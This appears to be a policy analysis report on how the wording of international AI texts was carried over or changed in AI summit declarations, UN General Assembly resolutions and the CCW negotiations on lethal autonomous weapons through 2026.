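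The November 2026 declaration also does better on his four tests than its predecessors. It separates the duties of developers from those of governments, and its promise to publish evaluation findings is a modest reporting duty. It still has no review date and no path to a treaty. The drop from 28 countries to nine could fit Floridi's view that such texts are losing their force, or it could reflect a more demanding text.

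The larger claim, that declarations make binding rules less likely, is harder to test. Floridi says that evidence of successive declarations raising the chance of binding agreements would disprove it. There is no such evidence, but the lack of a treaty could also mean that the United States and China never wanted one, just as some states did not want a forest treaty in 1992. The history he uses in support is ambiguous too. Technology companies spent about fifteen years issuing codes that changed little, and then the EU passed binding laws. The codes may have delayed those laws, or they may have convinced legislators that nothing else would work. Floridi replies that the EU could legislate because it was a powerful regulator with a defined field, and that no one has that position internationally.

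Some of his examples of false protection don't fit the timeline. He cites Australia's automated recovery of welfare debts and a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud as harms in countries that had adopted AI ethics principles. Both systems were running before either country accepted the OECD principles in 2019, so the principles cannot have given anyone a false sense of security when the governments introduced the systems.

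The best reply to Floridi is that old declarations can expose the absence of rules as well as hide it. Transformer criticised the French draft by comparing it with what France had accepted at Bletchley and the thresholds ministers had promised in Seoul. Without those texts, the draft would have looked like an ordinary statement about inclusive technology. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained within a day or so that the November 2026 declaration was too weak, so it did not mislead people who follow the subject. Legislators have also used voluntary promises as a starting point, as California did when it made safety frameworks compulsory.

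Floridi accepts that campaigners and litigants can quote unenforced principles, but he objects that this is not the same as governing. His objection is fair, and that defence of the principles does not apply to the wider public, who are unlikely to compare drafts. Nobody has yet measured whether summit declarations make voters or ministers less interested in legislation, so for now the inflation argument is strongest as advice to drafters. A declaration that set a date and named a person responsible for meeting it would be harder to forget than the Seoul thresholds were.

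### Neither floor nor ceiling

The wording agreed in 2023 and 2024 did not set a minimum for later declarations. The February 2025 statement dropped all three substantive points, and most of the governments that had accepted them signed it anyway. The later recovery does not change this, because a minimum has to hold even when a host would prefer weaker wording.

The earlier wording did not stop countries from going further either. In November 2026 nine countries went beyond Bletchley on loss of control and testing, and used a stronger verb. They were limited instead by how many governments were willing to join.

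The summits' institutions have lasted better than their language. In Seoul, leaders said they wanted an international network of bodies that study AI safety. Governments later created one, and it continued under a new name. The November 2026 signatories gave it a role in making evaluation results comparable between countries, but did not mention the statement that had called for it.

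## United Nations General Assembly resolutions on AI

Agreed wording ought to last longer in the UN General Assembly than at AI summits. A state that follows up an earlier General Assembly resolution has to start from the old text and show every change, while a summit host can draft a new text from scratch.

Between March 2024 and August 2025 the Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI, all without a vote. The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, and China led that of resolution 78/311. The Global Digital Compact is a set of commitments on digital technology, annexed to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Resolution 79/325 set the terms for the scientific panel on AI and the annual Global Dialogue on AI governance that governments had promised in the Compact.

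| Text | Military AI | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, March 2024 | Outside the definition of the phrase | Defined by nine qualities | "Must be respected, protected and promoted"; states should stop using systems that cannot comply |
| 78/311, July 2024 | Outside the resolution | Six of the nine qualities | "Must be respected" |
| Compact, September 2024 | Outside the commitments | The goal is a "safe and secure digital future" | Oversight of technology should advance their "full enjoyment" |
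| 79/325, August 2025 | Outside the resolution and the work of both bodies | A topic for the Dialogue, with no definition | A topic for the Dialogue |

### The American definition

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from the White House's 2023 agreement with AI companies, and American diplomats brought it to the UN. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the draft that became General Assembly resolution 78/265, uses it at least 17 times, including once in the title. For the purpose of the resolution, the phrase covers only systems "in the non-military domain" that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy preserving, oriented towards sustainable development and responsible, and that fully respect human rights and international law.

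Any government that quoted this definition also repeated the exclusion of military AI. The exclusion probably helped the draft attract sponsors, because governments could support it without discussing their armed forces. Fifty-five countries, including Türkiye and South Africa, had sponsored the draft by 11 March. China joined them later, before the Assembly adopted the text on 21 March.

The sponsors gave human rights a separate paragraph, in which states agreed that these rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of an AI system. States also called on one another to "refrain from or cease" using any system that cannot operate within international human rights law or that puts people's rights at undue risk. This is the most demanding request in the four texts because complying could mean ending the use of a system. Each government still decides for itself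 whether any of its systems falls into either category.

### What China kept

Resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about helping developing countries to build and use AI. It reaffirms the American resolution by name and uses "safe, secure and trustworthy" five times. It copies most of the American definition of that phrase, including the list of eleven life-cycle stages from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", but omits the last three of the nine qualities, on privacy, sustainable development and responsibility.

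The drafters instead wrote of a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society". The phrase resembles Chinese official language, but governments had already agreed on it at a UN summit on the information society in 2003. China could therefore use a term it liked and present it as agreed language.

States repeated that human rights "must be respected", but the sentence no longer mentioned protecting or promoting them. They also left out the American text's call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Omitting this call may reflect the narrower subject more than any Chinese objection, since a resolution about training and infrastructure has less need of it and China had co-sponsored the American text.

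The drafters moved the military exclusion out of the definition and applied it to the whole resolution, which "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the military side of AI very important too.

Fu also immediately used the new wording against the United States. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and he argued that American restrictions on investment in China's AI, chip and quantum computing industries did not foster one. Because the United States had supported the resolution, it could dispute only whether the principle applied to the restrictions.

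### The Compact and its limit

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* extended the military exclusion beyond AI to subjects such as internet access and data. Governments agreed that all its objectives, principles, commitments and actions apply "in the non-military domain". The sentence was already in the third draft of August 2024.

Governments disputed other parts of that text. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), more than ten states broke the silence procedure on the Compact. When leaders met to adopt the Pact for the Future that September, Russia submitted a last-minute amendment with Belarus, North Korea and others, which the Assembly declined to consider. The military exclusion stayed unchanged throughout, so if any states wanted to remove it, they had little support.

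The Compact also contained the mandate for the two new bodies, the panel and the Dialogue, but governments left their composition and working methods for the next round of talks. The Compact's AI section, the United Nations' *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways of financing AI projects in developing countries.

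### What the drafts show

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran those talks from January 2025. They published a first draft in March and then five revisions. Two changes made between June and August are most relevant to this report.

| Version | Military exclusion | What would follow the first two Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 2, 4 June | Mentioned as a feature of the Compact | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
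| Revision 3, 24 June | Covers the resolution | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Covers the resolution and the activities of both bodies | A negotiated declaration, which companies and campaign groups could also endorse |
| Final text, 26 August | As in revision 4 | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) listed the military exclusion among the additions in revision 3, but revision 2 already contained a weaker form. That earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), recalled that the Compact concerned actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". The exclusion therefore entered the talks as a description of what governments had already agreed.

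In the United Nations' third revision, the drafters took the exclusion of military AI almost word for word from the previous year's Chinese-led resolution. The draft "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". This limited the resolution, but someone could still have argued that the panel was free to study military uses. The fourth revision removed that ambiguity by stating that "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" are also limited to the non-military domain.

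The stricter sentence was easy to miss. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) described a different paragraph as the main substantive change and did not list the stricter sentence among the other notable updates. The ambassadors published drafts without brackets or country names, so the drafts don't show which delegation asked for it.

*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), an article by the British digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, objected to the exclusion during the talks. It warned that the exclusion could put many "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military applications, beyond the reach of the new bodies. It also asked for links to the UN's human rights office and its procedures for reviewing countries' records. The final text kept the exclusion and did not include the links.

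The Group of 77, which negotiates with China, did better. In June it said it could not support the draft, and it wanted institutions that would help developing countries with their own AI policies and laws. Revision 2 had only the words "capacity gaps" on this subject. Revision 3, which came a week after Global Partners Digital reported the objection, expanded those words into a passage on computing power, skills and access to AI, and added a paragraph on the work of UN agencies. The timing suggests that the bloc's refusal had an effect.

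### The declaration that became consultations

The other change concerned the outcome of the governments' talks. Under revision 3, the Assembly would have adopted a resolution on AI governance before reviewing the Compact in its 2027–28 session. CADE reported that this was contentious. In revision 4 the ambassadors replaced the resolution with a declaration, but they also changed "consultations" to "intergovernmental negotiations".

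The two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called revision 4 the final draft and put it under a silence procedure on 17 July, giving delegations until 1 p.m. on 18 July to object. The text changed again before adoption, so at least one delegation presumably objected.

The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), drops the declaration. Instead, the Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold "consultations" to agree on common understandings, which will feed into the review of the Compact. Revision 3 had also mentioned consultations, but on a resolution for the Assembly to adopt. The final text keeps revision 4's phrase "common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance", but it names no document and does not require the understandings to be written down for governments to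 adopt.

Some governments thus tried to get a negotiated text on AI governance and failed. The United States probably opposed it, since it later objected to both bodies, but others did not want states to negotiate such a text alone. Global Partners Digital had urged that the Dialogue avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes", since campaigners would have had no vote on them.

Revision 3 included a request that the Secretary-General consider government nominees for the panel and a limit of two members of one nationality. Revision 4 omitted both. The last round of bargaining restored them in the final text, which also kept revision 4's limit of two people from one company or university. The nationality limit matters because the United States and China have so many of the leading researchers.

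The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records statements made when the Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said nobody should mistake the group's "considerable flexibility" for a compromise on its core priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the agreement showed the UN was relevant to technology's effects on societies and human rights.

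### What the limit leaves out

The Compact's military exclusion applied to commitments made by governments. Resolution 79/325 extended it to the work of forty scientists, whose annual report is meant to cover the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

Suppose a company sells the same language model to hospitals and to an army, which uses it to help choose targets. The panel can review research on the model's errors in hospitals, but assessing the same errors when the army uses the model would exceed its mandate, even though the hospital findings would be relevant to targeting. The drafters did not explain how to treat research that applies to both uses.

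The Assembly deals with military AI separately. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), governments had discussed the subject only in smaller groups outside the UN until the Assembly adopted its first resolution on it in December 2024. That resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, reuses the list of life-cycle stages from the American resolution and states that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Autonomous weapons are discussed in separate talks in Geneva. The civilian and military resolutions each make clear which domain they cover, and no single forum deals with systems used in both.

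### The first Global Dialogue

Agreement on the new bodies was weakening before either had met in full. In early 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the forty panel members recommended by the Secretary-General. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate calling the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Six months earlier, the United States had not forced a vote on the resolution that created them.

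The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. The United Nations describes it as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. Its agenda included respect for human rights because resolution 79/325 lists it as a topic for discussion.

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars, compared delegations' written statements. Those from the Group of 77 and China, Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars conclude that countries are divided over the need for an approach based on human rights.

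That conclusion may be too strong. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, so its silence in Geneva can hardly mean that it rejects the idea. The statements do show that governments which had accepted human rights wording by consensus felt no need to repeat it when speaking for themselves, and having the topic on the agenda did not oblige them to discuss it.

The scholars also found that the statements contained very little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security, partly because the mandate kept military aspects of AI off the agenda. The UN Security Council, which has no such limit, held its own meeting on AI that September. Universal access to AI technology was the most common theme in Geneva, and the scholars think it is the most likely to lead to commitments.

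The Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identifies child protection as one of the summary's recurring themes. The article predicts that the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its Co-Chairs have to work towards the common understandings.

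### The vote on Russia's draft

In late November 2026 Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all 193 members, to approve a resolution on AI. The resolution was meant to support the panel and the Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it.

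The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) gives 42. The higher figure is probably right, because it brings the total to 183, the number of countries that took part in another vote at the meeting, on sand and dust storms.

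The 79 countries made up 58 percent of those voting yes or no, which was enough, but only 41 percent of the UN's members.

Opponents defended the earlier agreement. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed its substance. That process is probably the review of the Compact. The 2027 Dialogue feeds into that review under resolution 79/325, and the Assembly may then decide whether the two bodies continue. A new resolution on their work in 2026 would have come before both steps.

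The United Kingdom said that the vote proved the text lacked consensus, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected instead that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against it.

Russia replied that it was not creating duplicate processes. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the panel and the Dialogue, so governments on both sides appealed to the 2025 text. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

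Russia had also borrowed agreed wording. Its draft excluded military AI, and Kommersant quotes a sentence requiring that human rights be respected, protected and promoted at every stage of an AI system's life, which matches the opening of the human rights paragraph in the American resolution of 2024. The borrowing made it awkward for Western governments to criticise the draft's substance, which may be one reason most of their reported objections concerned procedure. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, accused them of trying to obstruct the draft and said its supporters wanted to build a digital future free of dictates from a few states and corporations.

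The appeal to an earlier commitment did not stop the majority. An Assembly resolution does not bind the Assembly later, so defenders of the earlier resolution could only argue that breaking with it was unwise. Winning by vote still had a drawback for Russia, because wording adopted that way carries less weight than wording adopted by consensus, and opponents can say in 2027 that they never accepted it. Kommersant reported that the full Assembly, which has the same members as the committee, would take up the draft in December 2026.

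### Which wording held

The military exclusion was the most durable wording. Governments repeated it in all four texts and made it stricter over time. Russia kept it even in a draft that split the Assembly. It prevents the panel and the Dialogue from studying military AI unless the Assembly changes their mandate. There is weaker evidence that it held governments back, because only campaigners are on record as wanting the two bodies to go further. The countries with the most advanced military AI had strong reasons to prefer the limit, and would probably have insisted on it without an earlier text to cite.

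The 2024 resolution defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" by nine qualities, but the 2025 resolution uses the phrase without a definition, as one item in a list of topics. A government that quotes the 2025 resolution commits itself to almost nothing by using the phrase. The earlier definition therefore set neither a minimum nor a maximum for the later text, although anyone can still revive it.

The human rights wording set only a low minimum for later texts. No government removed the subject, and in 2026 a country that few would have expected to quote the general statement that rights apply to AI repeated it. However, the second resolution omitted the first's call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The later texts cover different subjects, which explains some of the loss, but campaigners also asked for stronger human rights mechanisms in 2025 and did not get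 them.

None of the earlier texts limited how formal the outcome of the Dialogue could be. Supporters of a negotiated declaration lost because other delegations opposed it, and no published account describes those opponents citing the Compact as the most they could accept.

### Calls for a UN convention

On 22 September 2026 the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, told the Assembly that a common international legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) discusses his speech alongside those of other leaders. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. Finland and Norway launched an appeal, initially supported by 22 leaders, to test frontier models before release and explore an international institution.

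Others were less enthusiastic. Japan pointed to the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code, India defended each nation's right to shape its own AI industry, and Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said in a speech that his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia".

The 2025 talks are a discouraging precedent for Erdoğan. Governments could not agree even to negotiate a non-binding declaration, and a convention would need a mandate that goes much further. As long as the Assembly seeks consensus, the United States alone could block that mandate.

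A majority could still start treaty negotiations. In December 2019 Russia won a vote to begin negotiating a UN treaty on cybercrime, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. The United States and the European Union opposed the move. The opponents joined the talks anyway to influence the result, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote. Russia's draft on AI also received 79 votes in favour, but it only supports existing bodies and gives nobody a mandate to write a treaty.

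The comparison is limited because in 2019 the United States preferred to shape a treaty it disliked, but in 2026 it told the Assembly that even a scientific panel exceeded the UN's powers. If the United States stayed away, a convention would not bind the country where most of the largest AI companies are based. Delegations would also have to decide whether to reopen the military exclusion, and those who wanted to keep it could cite four consensus texts.

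As a member of the Council of Europe, Türkiye can already sign that organisation's binding AI treaty, but it was not among the 17 signatories in September 2025.

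## The talks on autonomous weapons

Türkiye's support for a UN convention on AI does not extend to weapons. On 4 September 2026, less than three weeks before Erdoğan's speech, a Turkish delegate told a group of governmental experts in Geneva that their work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, according to a machine-generated UN transcript. The experts were finishing a text on lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. They adopted it by consensus the same day. In November a conference of governments asked the group to develop the text into an "instrument" by 2028, without specifying whether that would be a treaty or a set of voluntary norms.

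The General Assembly's texts on civilian AI exclude military uses, so most of the bargaining over wording on weapons takes place in Geneva.

### The convention and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) entered into force in December 1983, according to UN News' *Experts wrap up Geneva session on inhumane weapons treaty* (2005). The main treaty contains general provisions, and five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two of the protocols. The newest, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war, dates from 2003. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be the sixth protocol.

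The convention's 128 parties customarily decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the 2001 review conference, a CCW committee drafted a statement for the president to read out, affirming that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". The statement describes past practice and does not itself forbid a vote, but none of the accounts of the November 2026 conference mentions an attempt to call one.

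The parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can join. Despite the name, most of its members are diplomats and military lawyers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and campaign groups may attend its open sessions.

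### Eleven principles

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted, ten of them in 2018. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces an extract. The most important principles restate international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Under them, this law continues to apply fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states must check whether a new weapon would be illegal. Other principles concern theft by terrorists, risk assessment and the peaceful uses of the technology.

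The principle added to the list in 2019 concerns "human-machine interaction", which should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law. The extent of that interaction depends on the circumstances and the weapon. The phrase "human control" does not appear anywhere in the list. Russia and the United States could both accept the principle because it sets no minimum level of interaction. The parties also affirmed the whole list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" to protect themselves against being quoted later.

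Much of the wording nevertheless reappeared in the group's draft, which delegates call the rolling text. The table compares the principles with the 18 December version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

| Subject | Guiding principles, 2019 | Draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | "Continues to apply fully" | "Applies fully" |
| Responsibility | Accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" | The same, with "responsibility" added |
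| Command | Accountability through a "responsible chain of human command and control" | The same phrase |
| Legal checks on new weapons | States "must" make them | States "should" conduct them, "in addition to their legal obligations" |
| Human role | "Human-machine interaction" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Prohibited uses | None listed | Systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit |

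The verb became weaker only in the row on legal checks, and the change did not last. By September 2026 the Turkish delegate was listing the paragraph on legal reviews among those that contained "must". The delegate added that Türkiye would carry out reviews only to the extent of its own obligations, because it has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them. Both texts describe the review as covering the "study, development, acquisition, or adoption" of a weapon, which comes almost word for word from that protocol.

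One paragraph of the draft places civilians and combatants under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience", a phrase that appears in the CCW's preamble and dates back to the Hague peace conference of 1899.

### Control or judgement

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots have adopted it, as have many of the governments that want a treaty. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012. Russia has argued that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

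A commander can exercise "judgement" before launching a weapon and then leave it alone, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does after launch. "Meaningful" implies a standard that an army could fail to meet, while "appropriate" leaves more of the assessment to the army.

The group's draft combined one noun from each side and qualified them with "context-appropriate". In September 2025, delegations were still debating what this meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Eleven European states, including France, Germany and Italy, had submitted a paper on the "human element" that year. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it beside an American paper on autonomy.

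The phrase also lost force in successive drafts. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 draft would have banned systems that operated without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In the December 2025 version, such control "is needed to ensure" compliance with the law, and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. Under this wording, a government could use a system without such control and argue that it had broken no prohibition, provided that the attack itself was lawful.

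A hypothetical case shows what each wording would allow. An army releases fifty drones over twenty square kilometres of farmland. The drones are programmed to attack anything they recognise as an artillery gun during the next six hours.

Under the American phrase, a commander who understood the drones and had good reason to think there were no civilians in the area could launch them and take no further part. Under "meaningful human control", as the ICRC and campaigners use it, the commander would also have to foresee what the drones were likely to hit. Six hours might be too long to predict this, since farmers could return with machinery that looks like a gun from above. The commander would probably also need a way to call the drones back.

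The December draft falls between the two. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and the army in the example has done most of this. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "and/or", a timer that destroys the drones after six hours would be enough, even if nobody could contact them before then. States should also restrict the use of such weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out sending them to hunt individual soldiers, a restriction close to the one Stop Killer Robots wants, but like the draft's other limits it is only something that states "should" do.

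### What the group cut in September

The group met for ten days in 2026, five in March and five from 31 August (UNODA, 2026). On the last day, 4 September, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists these as requirements that the systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The two delegations had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the pace of changes.

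This report and *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, summarise the same Washington Post article, so they do not confirm each other. The Post relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. The meeting was closed, with the cameras off and observers outside, and no public record exists to check the account against.

If the account is right, most of these safeguards were recent. Of them, the December draft contains only "due regard for ethical considerations". It does not include the words "predictable" and "reliable" or a requirement to review each target. Negotiators had therefore added the others during 2026 and lost them within months. They could not defend them as agreed text, because the group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

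The United States took a weaker position on human review in Geneva than in its own rules. Tan reports that the Pentagon directive the Biden administration issued in 2023 contains provisions similar to those the diplomats had deleted. But in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and it had not published a new version by late September. American diplomats may have wanted to avoid committing internationally to wording that their own government was about to change.

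Treaty supporters did better on the definition. In August the ICRC (2026) had called the description of an autonomous weapon in paragraph 25 essential and warned against narrowing it. Some delegations proposed defining the weapons by the purpose they were designed for or by their main function. The group did not adopt these proposals, as its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a manufacturer cannot take a weapon outside the text by describing it as an aid to human operators.

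He also recorded how to read an exception for a "specific group of targets". A missile that an officer fires at a particular tank formation they have identified is by implication outside the definition, while a drone that selects its own targets from all the tanks in an area is inside it.

Türkiye limited the effect of the agreed text in another way. Its delegate stated that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct human control. Any state that argues after 2026 that the phrase requires more will have to respond to that statement.

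### "Without prejudging its nature"

In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group the mandate under which it wrote this text. As quoted in a CCW (2025) document, the mandate told the group to "consider and formulate" elements of a future instrument. The group had to work by consensus and could not decide in advance what kind of instrument this would be, a condition the parties expressed as "without prejudging its nature". Elements are parts of a text, not a text ready for signature, and an instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct.

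Treaty supporters got one hint in their favour, because the group had to take into account "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention", all of which are binding. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Government of the Netherlands, includes this quotation and notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate. The parties had hoped for a result before the end of 2025.

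By then many governments thought the work was done. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and in November a joint CCW (2025) paper called the draft a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate. The group still continued into 2026. Opening the final session, in den Bosch read out the mandate and added "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. This gave him an answer to delegations that wanted to start on a treaty and to any content to finish without a text.

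In den Bosch presented the result later in September to the committee preparing the November conference, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. In its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), made a few days before the final cuts, Human Rights Watch had called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework.

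### The November conference

The mandate expired in 2026, so the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November had to decide what would follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a year of negotiations on a protocol, based on the September elements, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold's newsletter, published by Lex International, is pro-treaty, but it is the most detailed public account of the talks.

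Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee in charge of the mandate, proposed two years of work with more negotiating days, again leading to a protocol. The United States wanted five years of work towards a non-binding text. Britain, France and Germany preferred to leave the legal status open. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding text in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist, a legal news service, described them less firmly, as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

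Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. It also cited its 2024 paper, where it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states. The last of the 2019 principles has a very similar phrase about "military necessity and humanitarian considerations", so Russia could present its position as one everybody had already accepted.

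A procedural dispute delayed the conference's discussion of autonomous weapons. Russia objected to the practice of letting observer organisations speak, which mainly concerned the European Union, as Løvold (2026) had predicted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. The delegates then argued about a few words, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the changes day by day.

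| Stage | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2023 | "Consider and formulate" | "A set of elements of an instrument" |
| Seven states, October 2026 | Negotiate for 25 days in 2027 | A draft protocol |
| Peru, 23 October | Negotiate for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A "draft protocol" |
| Thursday, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
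| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Adopted text, 21 November | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

On the Thursday, "consider and formulate" appeared in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate". The phrase comes from the 2023 mandate, so whoever proposed it was asking the conference to repeat that mandate, and could point out that every party had already accepted those words.

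Another bracketed sentence would have limited the instrument mainly to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". During the night the treaty supporters offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", then gave up the presumption. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to agree to negotiations of any kind. By 3.30 a.m. the draft no longer contained "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions".

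The final document gives the group a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, starting from the elements in its September report. The group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Press reports differ about who was responsible. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), published on the last scheduled day, named Russia in its headline. The Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, named the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. Both accounts are fair, since the United States opposed a binding result throughout and Russia was reportedly the state that objected to the word "negotiate" at the end.

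Treaty supporters made almost all the concessions, largely because of what would have happened if the conference had failed. The expert group would have ceased to exist, and the September report would have remained as a record with no one assigned to develop it. Russia and the United States could accept that outcome. Most treaty supporters thought it worse than a weak mandate, so they kept lowering their demands until Russia stopped objecting.

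Stop Killer Robots disagreed. Before the conference, it had said that a mandate without a specified outcome would waste resources and that states should reject it, presumably because a clear failure would have pushed governments to negotiate elsewhere.

### The route through New York

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members. The resolution's operative text asked the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

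On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. All of them except North Korea are parties to the CCW, where one objection can block a decision.

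The vote shows less support for a treaty than it seems to. The resolution does not ask for a treaty. It uses "instrument", the neutral word from the 2023 mandate, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it. Some of the 163 states in favour must have done so, because only 98 were counted a few weeks later as supporting or open to binding rules. The Assembly had also sent the matter back to Geneva, where a majority cannot decide the outcome.

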